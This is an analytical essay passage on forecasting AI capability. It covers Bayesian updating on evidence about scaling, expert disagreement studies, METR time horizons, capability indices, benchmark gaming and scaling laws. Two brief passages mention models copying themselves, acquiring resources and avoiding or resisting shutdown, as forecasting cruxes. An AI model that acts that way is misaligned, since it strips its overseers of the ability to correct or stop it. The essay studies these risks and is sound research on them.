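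The better observation depends on what the forecaster needs to know. Both kinds of sufficiency imply general catastrophic capability by the end of 2036, so the invention test is more useful to someone who only wants to forecast whether that capability arrives by then. It would move the probability from 77% to 92% or 64%, depending on the result, while the unfamiliar tasks would move it to 88% or 70%. Someone deciding whether to study the safety of language models or of their possible successors would learn more from the unfamiliar tasks.

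### Why "no wall so far" teaches so little

People who expect scaling to work often point out that critics have predicted a wall for years and that none has appeared. The strength of this argument depends on how likely those critics thought continued gains were. Suppose a sceptic gave each year of steady gains a 50% chance, while believers in scaling gave it 95%. If the years are independent, five years of steady gains multiply the odds in favor of scaling by about 25, which raises a 50% probability to 96%. If the sceptic gave each year a 90% chance, the same five years multiply the odds by only 1.3, which raises 50% to 57%.

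Many current sceptics are of this less easily refuted kind. Some expect language models to keep improving at the same things for as long as computing power and data keep growing, but think that growth will run out before the models can transform the world. These sceptics must still believe that the models are improving too slowly at something, which might be coming up with new scientific ideas. Progress in that ability would be much better evidence than the next benchmark record.

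A sceptic can also decline to make any near-term predictions. Paul Christiano objected to this in 2023, in a discussion of whether AI could have a large economic effect before AGI exists. He argued that someone who thinks it can't must believe the effect will stop growing at some level, and so must assign a low probability to growth beyond that level.

Suppose today's kind of AI adds $1 billion a year to the economy, and a sceptic thinks it will never add $10 trillion. There are four tenfold steps between those figures. If the sceptic thinks the ceiling is equally likely to fall within any of the four, they give growth to $10 billion a 75% chance and growth to $100 billion a 50% chance, so each step is evidence against their view. They can avoid this by being certain that the ceiling is between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, in which case the first three steps aren't evidence either way and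 the last one refutes the view. But they then have to explain why $1 trillion is possible and $10 trillion isn't.

A theory about the brain's learning algorithm, such as Byrnes's, has no implications for software revenue. A forecaster who wants to use revenue as evidence therefore needs a revenue forecast under each hypothesis, which can come from facts about how much translation or customer service there is to automate. If those facts lead to the same forecast under both hypotheses, revenue is not evidence for either one, and the forecaster should track something else.

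Christiano thought the rapid growth in deep learning's capabilities, revenue and investment was nearly certain if scaling it up would transform the world, and about 25% likely if it would not, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 4. He reported raising his probability that scaling would soon lead to transformation from 25% to 50%, which triples the odds. Debating the 25% likelihood is far more useful than debating whether progress has been "impressive".

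### What people said would change their minds

The Forecasting Research Institute has run two projects that asked people in advance which events would change their views. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes the one from April and May 2023. The researchers recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, and asked them for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation by 2100. The worried group were all specialists, recommended by staff at the project's funder, Open Philanthropy, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions.

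The participants read, argued online and held video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worried participant spent 31. They learned to summarise each other's arguments well, but hardly converged. The sceptics' median forecast went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's went from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their forecasts attributed this to the attention that policymakers and the public paid to AI risk after GPT-4, rather than to anything the sceptics had said.

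The groups also searched for cruxes, mostly events that might happen by 2030. Participants estimated the probability of each crux and the probability of a catastrophe if it happened. From these answers, Rosenberg and colleagues calculated each crux's expected information as a percentage of what a participant would gain from knowing for certain whether AI would cause the catastrophe.

Even each participant's own best question scored low, with a median of about 5% in the worried group and 10% among the sceptics. For a worried participant, a score of 5% corresponds roughly to an event with a 20% chance of happening that would lower their estimate from 25% to 6% if it happened and raise it to 30% if it didn't.

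The question that most reduced the expected disagreement between the groups was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would find by the end of 2030 that models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, 22.7 percentage points apart, learning the answer would narrow the gap by 1.2 points on average, or about 5%. Most of this narrowing came from the case where no such abilities are found and the worried person becomes slightly less worried. A positive finding would widen that pair's gap to about 30 points, because the worried person would become much more worried and the sceptic's view would barely change.

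Several popular topics were uninformative to the median person in either group, including whether American economic growth would average 4% a year and whether the government would require testing of AI models. The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. Those people were superforecasters for the sceptics and, for the worried participants, five well-known researchers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

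Capability results can still change minds about scaling. A test result can distinguish a paradigm that is sufficient for catastrophic capability from one that isn't, even if it is nearly worthless for settling the dispute between the two groups. They hardly disagreed about capability. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median worried participant 88%, that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields. The groups disagreed about how soon this would happen, whether AI would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everyone and how well society would respond.

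For example, one of the project's mathematical questions was whether AI would be responsible by 2030 for solving the Collatz conjecture, or any of the open Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The median worried participant gave this a 10% chance and the median sceptic 20%.

By their own estimates, whether such a solution was found would barely affect either group's view of catastrophe. The worried group's median probability of catastrophe was 20% if one was found and about 24% if not, and the sceptics' medians were 0.12% and 0.10%. A solution would therefore be little evidence for either side of their dispute, however surprising it would have seemed to them in 2023. It may be better evidence about scaling, if a solution is more likely when scaling is sufficient than when it isn't. A forecaster can judge that fairly only by writing down those two probabilities before knowing whether a solution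 was found.

### Finding better questions

*Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), the institute's other project, tested a more systematic way to find informative questions. A conditional tree is a branching diagram of events that shows how much each would change the probability of a final outcome, in this case AI causing human extinction by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 specialists and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change the person's estimate, usually at three successive dates.

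A team then turned the answers into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters spent about a minute judging each one, which helped narrow the list, and then about 20 minutes on each remaining question. For comparison, they also rated popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

Among questions that resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones from forecasting sites. The highest-scoring question, at 3.6% of the maximum, was whether AI systems would be preventing large numbers of people from accessing their money, voting or moving freely. A question about whether revenue from deep learning would double every two years scored 1.7%, while the best popular question scored 0.28%. The popular questions' low scores are not surprising, because forecasting sites choose questions that people enjoy or that matter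 in themselves.

The ranking of individual questions is much less reliable than the overall comparison. Most of the top question's score came from one respondent, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and said it would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 10%. No difference between two individual questions was statistically significant. The quick first round was also a poor filter. McCaslin and colleagues drew one question at random from the bottom half, and it came second when a group of specialists rated the 2030 questions. All eight superforecasters had also taken part in the disagreement project, so the two studies partly measure the same people's opinions.

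Multiplying the separate effects of several warning signs can overstate their combined effect. In a follow-up survey, seven superforecasters said that if four high-scoring warning signs all happened, extinction would be about 11 times as likely as they currently thought. Multiplying the average increases they had given for each sign separately produces a factor of about 1,400. A few extreme answers inflate that figure, but the signs also overlap, since a world with one of them is more likely to have the others.

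### Indicators and trip wires

Governments and companies can't run an eight-week seminar for every decision, so they need a standing list of indicators to watch. Sarma and colleagues offer one in which each indicator bears on a dispute about AI's future.

| Area | What to watch | Dispute it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | Scores on reasoning tests designed so that memorised answers don't help | Whether current methods can reason in new situations |
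| Automation of AI research | Share of research and engineering tasks that AI does, and its part in new research directions | Whether AI will speed up its own development |
| Economic usefulness | Productivity, and adoption beyond early trials | How long economic change lags behind capability |
| Investment in computing | Cost of training runs, and whether capability still rises with spending | Whether returns to scale are diminishing |
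| Sensitive capabilities | Tests of cyber, biological and autonomous abilities | Whether models can carry out dangerous operations as well as describe them |

The list covers the right subjects, but it doesn't include likelihoods, and some of its entries combine strong and weak evidence. Under "investment in computing", for instance, a record price for a training run is weak evidence because almost everyone expects training runs to get more expensive, while a tenfold increase in spending that produced no new ability would be strong evidence. The list also describes only what progress would mean, and a forecaster needs to know what a lack of progress would mean too.

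Sarma and colleagues advise against using these indicators as trip wires, meaning thresholds that automatically trigger a response. They argue that thresholds are hard to specify in advance, that people dispute what a threshold means once a model crosses it, and that the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. Models have already passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests that were supposed to stay hard for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically.

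But this history is also a reason to fix thresholds in advance. Few people had decided beforehand what it would mean for a model to pass a bar exam, so when one did, people could conclude that the exam was mostly a test of memory. They may have been right, but someone who always waits for a result before deciding what it means can discount every result and never change their mind.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if we separate beliefs from actions. A law that shuts down data centers when a test score reaches 80% would be reckless, because the test might be flawed. Promising to change a probability is much safer, because the change is easy to reverse. Sarma and colleagues themselves recommend explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners who assume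 slow progress to reconsider that assumption, but they would still be free to choose what to do next.

Dangerous capabilities may justify a stronger commitment, because there may not be time for a long debate after a model acquires one. Developers' safety policies already require extra protections when a model reaches a stated level of ability. Missing a dangerous capability could do far more harm than the expense and delay of a false alarm.

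Any threshold can be met in a way that defeats its purpose. Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that some sceptics discounted certain questions, such as whether an AI would resist being shut down, because they imagined cases that would only technically count. Forecasters can guard against this by writing down the least impressive way an event could happen and giving that its own likelihoods. A "software project of several weeks" could be an original piece of engineering or a routine translation of old code into another language. If the original project has a 15% chance under insufficiency and the translation has an 80% chance, the forecaster will want to know which one the AI completed before making the larger update.

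### Early, cheap and hard to game

The most diagnostic observation would be a general catastrophic capability in a working system, but it would come too late to be much use. Every list of indicators has this problem to a lesser degree. In the conditional trees study, specialists found questions about 2050 to 2070 far more informative than questions about 2030 (5.9% of the maximum compared with 0.63%), while superforecasters saw little difference. If the specialists are right, anyone who has to act this decade will have to rely on weaker evidence, and should rank observations by how much can be learned from them before the decision is due.

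Good evidence can also take a lot of work to gather. The conditional trees project needed more than 20 interviews and a team of question writers, and McCaslin and colleagues suggest that most users should write only one or two questions per interview. Public forecasting is an easier way to keep such questions up to date, and Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) opened ten of them to anyone who wanted to predict. But the researchers suspected that complicated questions would attract fewer forecasters because they are less fun.

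Evidence that is easy to collect tends to be easier to game. Test questions leak into training data, companies tune their models to do well on famous benchmarks, and Sarma and colleagues report that scores on leading benchmarks often reach the ceiling within two years. The effect on the likelihood ratio is the same whether or not this is deliberate. Suppose the invention test has a flaw that gives any AI that should fail a 30% chance of passing anyway, perhaps because the human method was in its training data. The chance of a pass rises from 0.6 to 0.72 if scaling suffices, and from 0.1 to 0.37 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio of a pass falls from 6 to about 2, and the expected information falls from 0.21 bits to 0.09. It is often worth putting more effort into keeping a test secret than into making it harder.

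Sarma and colleagues consider the speed-up of AI research by AI to be the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and it could show up years before a catastrophic system does. But AI companies are the ones who can measure it, and they have commercial and legal reasons not to share what they find. Outsiders can infer it from indirect signs, but much less accurately.

People may also be tempted to track whatever is easiest to define. In a comment under *Bayesian updating in real life is mostly about understanding your hypotheses*, its author warns that people who look for something to bet on may search only where a bet is easy to write, like someone looking for lost keys under a streetlight. Benchmark scores and revenue have exact values and dates. Whether a model has had an original idea is harder to judge, but probably closer to what separates the hypotheses. Both sides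 can make such a question usable by choosing a panel of judges in advance, though there will be some argument about the verdict.

A forecaster with a few hours a month might therefore check easy-to-track measures each quarter, such as the length of task that models can complete, and expect them to change the forecast only slightly. Writing careful likelihoods is better reserved for two or three hard-to-game tests whose results will arrive in time, including at least one that the forecaster's favorite hypothesis could plausibly fail.

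## Reading the trend in measured capability

The length of task that models can complete gets the most attention of the measures that are easy to track. METR publishes the best-known figures. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes with 50% success, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It describes how hard the work is, though people often take it to mean how long a model can work alone. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task several times faster than a person would.

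### From human timings to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure's three steps. First, METR pays skilled professionals to work as quickly as they can on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, because one very slow person distorts it less than they would distort an ordinary average. If nobody has produced a reliable time for a task, an expert usually estimates one.

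Next, METR connects a model to software tools and runs it on each task several times. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail, and reviewers rescore any that tricked the scoring program.

The last step is to fit a curve. METR assumes that a model's odds of success depend on the human time *t* for the task:

odds of success = (*h* / *t*)^β

A computer finds the *h* and β that best match each model's passes and failures. The odds of success are 1 to 1 when *t* equals *h*, so *h* is the 50% time horizon, while β sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is two hours and β is 1, the model's odds of completing a four-hour task are 1 to 2, or a 33% chance.

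The same curve gives a horizon for any success rate. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon. That is a quarter of *h* if β is 1 and about a tenth if β is 0.6. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over an hour.

A model with a two-hour horizon can have much better or worse than even odds on a particular two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always passed about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

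### Joining many benchmarks into one index

A capability index puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from the research organisation Epoch AI. A simple average would not work, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have been tested on all of them. A model could score well just because it was tested on the easy ones.

Instead, the index gives each model a capability number and each benchmark a difficulty and a steepness, and assumes that

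expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−steepness × (capability − difficulty)))

A computer then searches for the numbers that best reproduce all the known scores at once. This lets us compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models' results link the tests. Only differences in capability affect the expected scores, so the index's makers can choose the zero point and the size of a unit.

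The formula also shows why a benchmark stops being useful once models score near the top. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 140 and a steepness of 0.1. Going from 140 to 150 on the index raises a model's expected score from 50% to 73%, but going from 170 to 180 raises it only from 95% to 98%. A few faulty questions could hide the second improvement. The index therefore continually needs new, harder benchmarks, and its estimate for the best model depends heavily on the newest few.

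It is unclear whether equal steps on such a scale are equal gains in ability. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that benchmarks can rank models but can't measure how much better one is than another, so they can't show whether progress is exponential or has slowed. If models went from making no scientific breakthroughs to making a few, that would transform the world, while a later rise in their success rate would matter much less. Time horizons have a more natural unit, but going from one hour to two need not take the same improvement as going from 50 to 100. A straight line on either graph is a regularity in the measurements, which a forecaster can use without assuming it is a law of intelligence.

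### What the record shows

METR's first time-horizon results, published in March 2025, showed that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR revised its task set, expanding it from 170 to 228 tasks. The number of tasks estimated to take eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR then compared doubling times on the old and new sets.

| Models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
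|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is a weak test of the revision's effect, because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. In the other two rows, growth looks faster on the revised tasks although the models are mostly the same, so a change of tasks can look like a change in progress. The revision lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend line steeper.

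The pace increased on both sets, as others had noticed earlier. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days that year, compared with 210 days historically.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), METR's latest update, reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. It reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or 110 days, which falls between January's figures of 131 and 89 days. The update therefore confirms a faster pace that began around 2024, but does not show a further acceleration during 2026.

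The forecast dates depend heavily on which rate is used. A working month is about 167 hours, or 2.6 doublings from 27 hours. Models would reach that in about 18 months at seven months per doubling, around the middle of 2028, or in about 9.5 months at 3.6 months per doubling, in September 2027. A working year of 2,000 hours would take until the middle of 2030 at the old rate and until late 2028 at the new one.

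The faster rate is about tenfold growth a year. An early 2026 LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, had already found that rate in the January data. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of spending on computing power, but growth had not slowed by November 2026.

### Noise, ceilings and single points

METR gives each horizon a confidence interval, which it calculates by repeatedly resampling its tasks and the model's attempts, refitting the curve each time, and measuring how widely the results vary. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. That is a range of 3.7 doublings, or about 26 months of progress at the old rate.

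The interval is so wide because METR had too few tasks that were hard enough for Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) notes that none of the roughly 230 tasks was longer than 30 hours. To estimate the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs plenty of tasks that the model usually fails. Without them, the shape of the assumed curve largely determines the estimate.

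As a result, a model's estimated horizon can fall when it does better on easy tasks. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the model's estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Occasional failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallow, so it stayed above 50% for longer. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, so it crossed 50% at a shorter task length.

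Leaving out the publicly available tasks reduced the estimate to 7 hours and 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 had done extremely well on a few public tasks in AI research. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. METR suspects the drop simply shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the estimate. In May 2026, METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours on this set of tasks was unreliable.

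One new model is therefore weak evidence that the pace has changed. Claude Opus 4.5, released two and a half months before Opus 4.6, had a measured horizon of 5.3 hours. Starting from that figure, the seven-month rate predicts 6.8 hours for Opus 4.6 and the 3.6-month rate predicts 8.6. The measured 12 hours is higher than both. If we treat the interval of 5 to 66 hours as a 95% range on a logarithmic scale, a result of 12 hours is only about 1.3 times as likely at the faster rate, which would raise a 50% probability of the faster rate to 56%. Both models took the same tasks, so some of the errors probably cancel. Even if this removed 40% of the noise, the result would still be less than twice as likely at the faster rate.

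Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, had given a median forecast of 24 hours for the longest time horizon at the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6 came out, Cotra wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, but cautioned against taking the 12 hours literally. METR reported 27 hours in November, which is close to the original median but comes from different tasks.

A doubling time fitted to many models is much more reliable than any single horizon. METR's interval for the doubling time since 2023 was 107 to 161 days, which excludes seven months. Having several models on each side of a change also makes it easier to tell a lasting change of slope from a single jump. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that public models alone could suggest a single jump at Anthropic's Mythos, but says unreleased models point to a lasting change in the company's pace.

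Adding longer tasks reduces the ceiling problem but is expensive. Timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost more than $1 million, according to *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*. If the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, adding tasks twice as long as the current horizon delays the problem by less than four months.

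### Tidy tasks and few human timings

Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too artificial to show whether AI could replace knowledge workers. A program must be able to score them, which leaves little room for judgement. They involve no cooperation or competition with others, and few penalise mistakes or require careful use of a limited resource.

METR accepts most of this. It says models did worse on its messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by an automatic check. It also found similar exponential trends in other fields, though the horizons themselves were very different. It expects horizons across all economically valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

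The November update added tasks that require more judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In another, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). These results are better evidence of what models still lack than another doubling of the time horizon on checkable tasks would be, but there are too few to show how quickly judgement is improving.

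Witkin also complains that METR timed a very small and biased sample of people. METR replies that these people average about five years of relevant experience and that most attended leading universities. That supports their competence, but the sample is still small. In the January revision, people had timed only 5 of the 31 longest tasks, and the other times were estimates. METR found that 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length, so the errors can be large. The longest estimates are more likely to be too high, and METR's tentative correction for this would reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25 to 40%.

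In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertain human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, would raise them by 28 to 47%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. An error that doubled every human time would also double every horizon, which would raise the trend line without making it steeper. A bias that grows with task length could change the slope. For example, METR may have given the hardest tasks to its strongest people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to check.

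A 50% success rate is also a low standard. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, points out that it doesn't measure reliability, and he considers unreliability the main weakness of generative AI. METR answers that the 80% trend is very similar to the 50% trend, so it expects similar trends at higher success rates. It has not measured a 99% horizon because that would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could ruin the result.

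Marcus also suspects that much of the recent progress came from tools, such as programs that run and check code, rather than from scaling the models. This matters if the question is whether larger networks alone will suffice, but if the paradigm is defined to include tools, such gains still count as scaling.

Companies can also train models for the test. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only a small number of tasks in METR's original set lasted a few hours, and that many of those were cybersecurity contests. A developer could therefore have extended a model's horizon, deliberately or not, by training it on such contests.

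### Benchmark hours and working hours

We can check the benchmark trend against how well agents do AI companies' own research work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates how often agents completed such work on their own. Between March and October, the estimated success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight hours.

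Success rates also varied by the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that the rate was 69% for communication and 43% for building research infrastructure. A single horizon for "research" therefore combines jobs that agents can almost take over with jobs they usually fail.

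The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, used figures like these to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do. By his calculation, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after he raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible assignments and faulty tools. He then estimated 80% horizons from models' ECI scores, using a rule of thumb that the horizon doubles with every five points. These estimates were roughly six hours for Google and nine hours for OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as his first figures.

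Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who already knows the code may need far less time, and Naam says the expected difference was up to tenfold. An OpenAI task that takes one of the company's researchers an hour might therefore count as a ten-hour task on METR's scale. Naam's comparison also depends on the rule of thumb. The highest 80% horizon on the METR chart he shows is four hours, for Mythos in early 2026, so the six and nine hours are extrapolations.

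Even so, a large gap remains, and reading a 27-hour horizon as more than three days of a researcher's work is probably wrong by a wide margin. The gap alone doesn't show that progress will be slow. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if working horizons grew at the same rate as benchmark horizons, they would be about 18 months behind at 3.6 months per doubling, or about three years behind at seven months per doubling.

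### Is the gap in the level or the slope?

Naam argues that the gap is also widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than METR's trend would predict. If he is right, AI's performance on real work could fall further behind its benchmark performance every year, and the benchmark would be a poor guide to when AI can automate research.

We can check this roughly by fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's four success rates, treating each task as if it took the geometric midpoint of its time band (about 2.8 or 5.7 hours).

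| Success rate | Horizon in March 2026 | Horizon in October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

How fast the horizon in real work grew depends on the success rate. At 50%, it grew almost as fast as METR's. The gap in level is also smaller at 50%, where METR's horizon of 27 hours is about 12 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. At 80%, the horizon in real work barely grew. The agents became much more likely to complete long tasks but hardly more reliable on short ones.

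The 80% row is fragile because it extrapolates the curve from tasks of two to eight hours down to tasks of about 15 minutes. If October's success rate on the longer band had been 30% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 36 minutes instead of 16, even though the agents would have done worse. Naam's figure for OpenAI is also 16 minutes, but it includes an upward adjustment that the table's figure does not.

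Slow growth at 80% may also be partly due to the assignments. If 15% of them were impossible as written, an agent would have to complete 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, however short they were. Researchers might also give agents harder work as they trust them more, which would hide some improvement. But if agents often make careless mistakes or misunderstand what a colleague wants, slow growth at 80% reflects a real limit, and METR's benchmark finding that the 50% and 80% trends are similar may not apply to actual work.

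The evidence is therefore strong for a gap in level but mixed for a gap in slope. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives another reason to suspect the slopes differ. The three measures on which it found acceleration mostly cover programming and mathematics, where companies can check answers automatically and train on the results. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

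### What the trend says about the four hypotheses

Suppose the forecaster with starting probabilities of 40%, 25%, 25% and 10% had asked in early 2025 whether METR's doubling time would be below four months in late 2026. The likelihoods below are illustrative.

| Hypothesis | Starting probability | Chance of a doubling time below four months | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | 40% | 0.5 | 45% |
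| Indirect sufficiency | 25% | 0.5 | 28% |
| Insufficiency | 25% | 0.3 | 17% |
| Catch-all | 10% | 0.4 | 9% |

The chance of general catastrophic capability by the end of 2036 rises from 77% to about 83%. The change is modest because many sceptics also expected steady gains of this kind. LeCun's argument, for instance, implies no limit on the length of programming tasks that AI can complete. The odds of sufficiency to indirect sufficiency stay at 8 to 5 because the result was equally likely under both.

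A trend is better evidence about when a paradigm will reach catastrophic capability than about whether it can. If general catastrophic capability requires month-long projects, the faster rate means it would arrive sooner, and a forecaster who is already fairly confident that the paradigm can get there should move their dates considerably earlier. The trend is more directly relevant to cyberattack, since METR's tasks include cybersecurity and an attack can require many steps in a row.

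A slowdown could be more informative than another year of growth. If the tests included tasks hard enough to measure the newest models, and the doubling time still returned to seven months or longer while companies kept increasing their computing power at the same rate, this would count against sufficiency. The slowdown would be weaker evidence if spending had slowed too, because a shortage of money or chips might have caused it.

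Forecasters could also track the 80% horizon in real work. At OpenAI, it would reach about two hours by the end of 2027 if it doubled every five months, but only about 27 minutes at the slower rate in the table. A forecaster could ask whether it will pass one hour by then, and might give that a 60% chance under sufficiency and 25% under insufficiency. The question should specify OpenAI's current method of estimating task lengths, because a new method could push the estimate past one hour even if the agents stayed the same.

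Neither series can show that an ability will appear if nothing in it requires that ability. For example, if no task requires an original scientific idea, models could reach a time horizon of one working year without ever having such an idea.

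## Checking whether the sources of progress can continue

A straight trend line doesn't show when the trend will end. Processor clock speeds rose for decades, then levelled off in the 2000s when manufacturers decided that faster clocks were no longer worth pursuing. To judge whether AI progress could stall in the same way, a forecaster has to look at its inputs: computing power (compute), data, reinforcement learning and better algorithms. For each input, the forecaster needs to estimate how much further it can grow and how much progress would remain if it stopped growing.

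### What a scaling law predicts

The scaling laws that link compute to prediction error often take the form

L(C) = E + A / C^a

Here *L* is the loss, or prediction error, of a model trained with compute *C*. Developers measure it on text the model has not seen, by averaging the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each piece of text that came next. A model that always gave the correct piece a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69. *E* is the error that no model can remove, because text is never fully predictable. Researchers estimate *A* and *a* from smaller training runs.

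As an illustration, let *C* be 1 for today's largest training run, and let *E* be 0.6, *A* be 0.4 and *a* be 0.1.

| Compute | Loss | Improvement from the last thousandfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 1 million | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 1 billion | 0.65 | 0.05 |

Each thousandfold increase in effective compute halves the distance to the floor. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, the first halving takes three years. If hardware stopped growing and only algorithms improved, at threefold a year, it would take a little over six years.

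Nobody knows where the floor is. With *E* at 0.5, *A* at 0.5 and *a* at 0.074, the formula gives the same losses in the first two rows and 0.68 in the third, so the measurements so far may not be enough to tell which curve is right. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says that near the floor, smaller gains in loss should correspond to larger gains in intelligence. A flattening loss curve therefore wouldn't prove that ability was flattening too.

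The formula also predicts only an average error, not which abilities a model will have. Pachocki's essay lists what OpenAI's models could do at each level of loss on a fixed sample of the company's own code. GPT-3.5, at about 0.99, could converse fluently. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could reason productively in steps. At about 0.76, a model began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. It was not at all clear beforehand that these abilities would appear at those levels. Pachocki expects more transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be. Even a forecaster who knew the loss of every model until 2030 would have to guess which of them could automate AI research.

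### Are sudden abilities an artefact of scoring?

Researchers call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones suddenly have it. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued in 2023 that many of these jumps come from how researchers score the tests. For example, a test might give a model credit for a ten-step task only if it completes every step.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
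|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

A skill can improve steadily while the score measuring it stays near zero and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 models partial credit for arithmetic, the scores rose gradually instead of suddenly.

This probably explains many jumps, but it doesn't make them unimportant. An attacker who gets past nine of ten defences has not broken in, so the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters. Partial-credit scores can also give advance warning only if someone chose the right measure before the jump, which is hard for tasks that combine many skills. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but the run of major results surprised its staff.

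The dispute should mainly change how forecasters interpret failure. A model that scores 3% on a set of multi-step tasks might get 70% of the steps right and be close to success, or it might lack the relevant skills and occasionally succeed by luck. Success rates on individual steps help distinguish these cases. If those rates have risen smoothly from 70% to 90%, a jump in the score from 3% to 35% is no evidence of a new kind of intelligence.

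### Compute

Spending on compute can't keep growing at its current rate for long. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That is close to $40 billion a year, up from $433 million in 2023. OpenAI's spending is tripling every year. If Anthropic's spending kept quadrupling every year, it would reach about $2.6 trillion a year in late 2029 and $10 trillion in late 2030, roughly a third of current US GDP.

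Power and chip supply also limit training runs. In 2024, Jaime Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that these would be the tightest constraints, but that runs of about 2 × 10^29 operations would still be feasible by 2030. Genewein and colleagues think growth might continue without major obstacles until the end of the decade, which would multiply effective compute by about 1,000. They consider it equally possible that the current paradigm will reach its natural limits by then.

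A company with a flat budget could still expand its compute, though much more slowly than today, because the computing power a dollar buys has grown about 1.5-fold a year for six decades.

### Data

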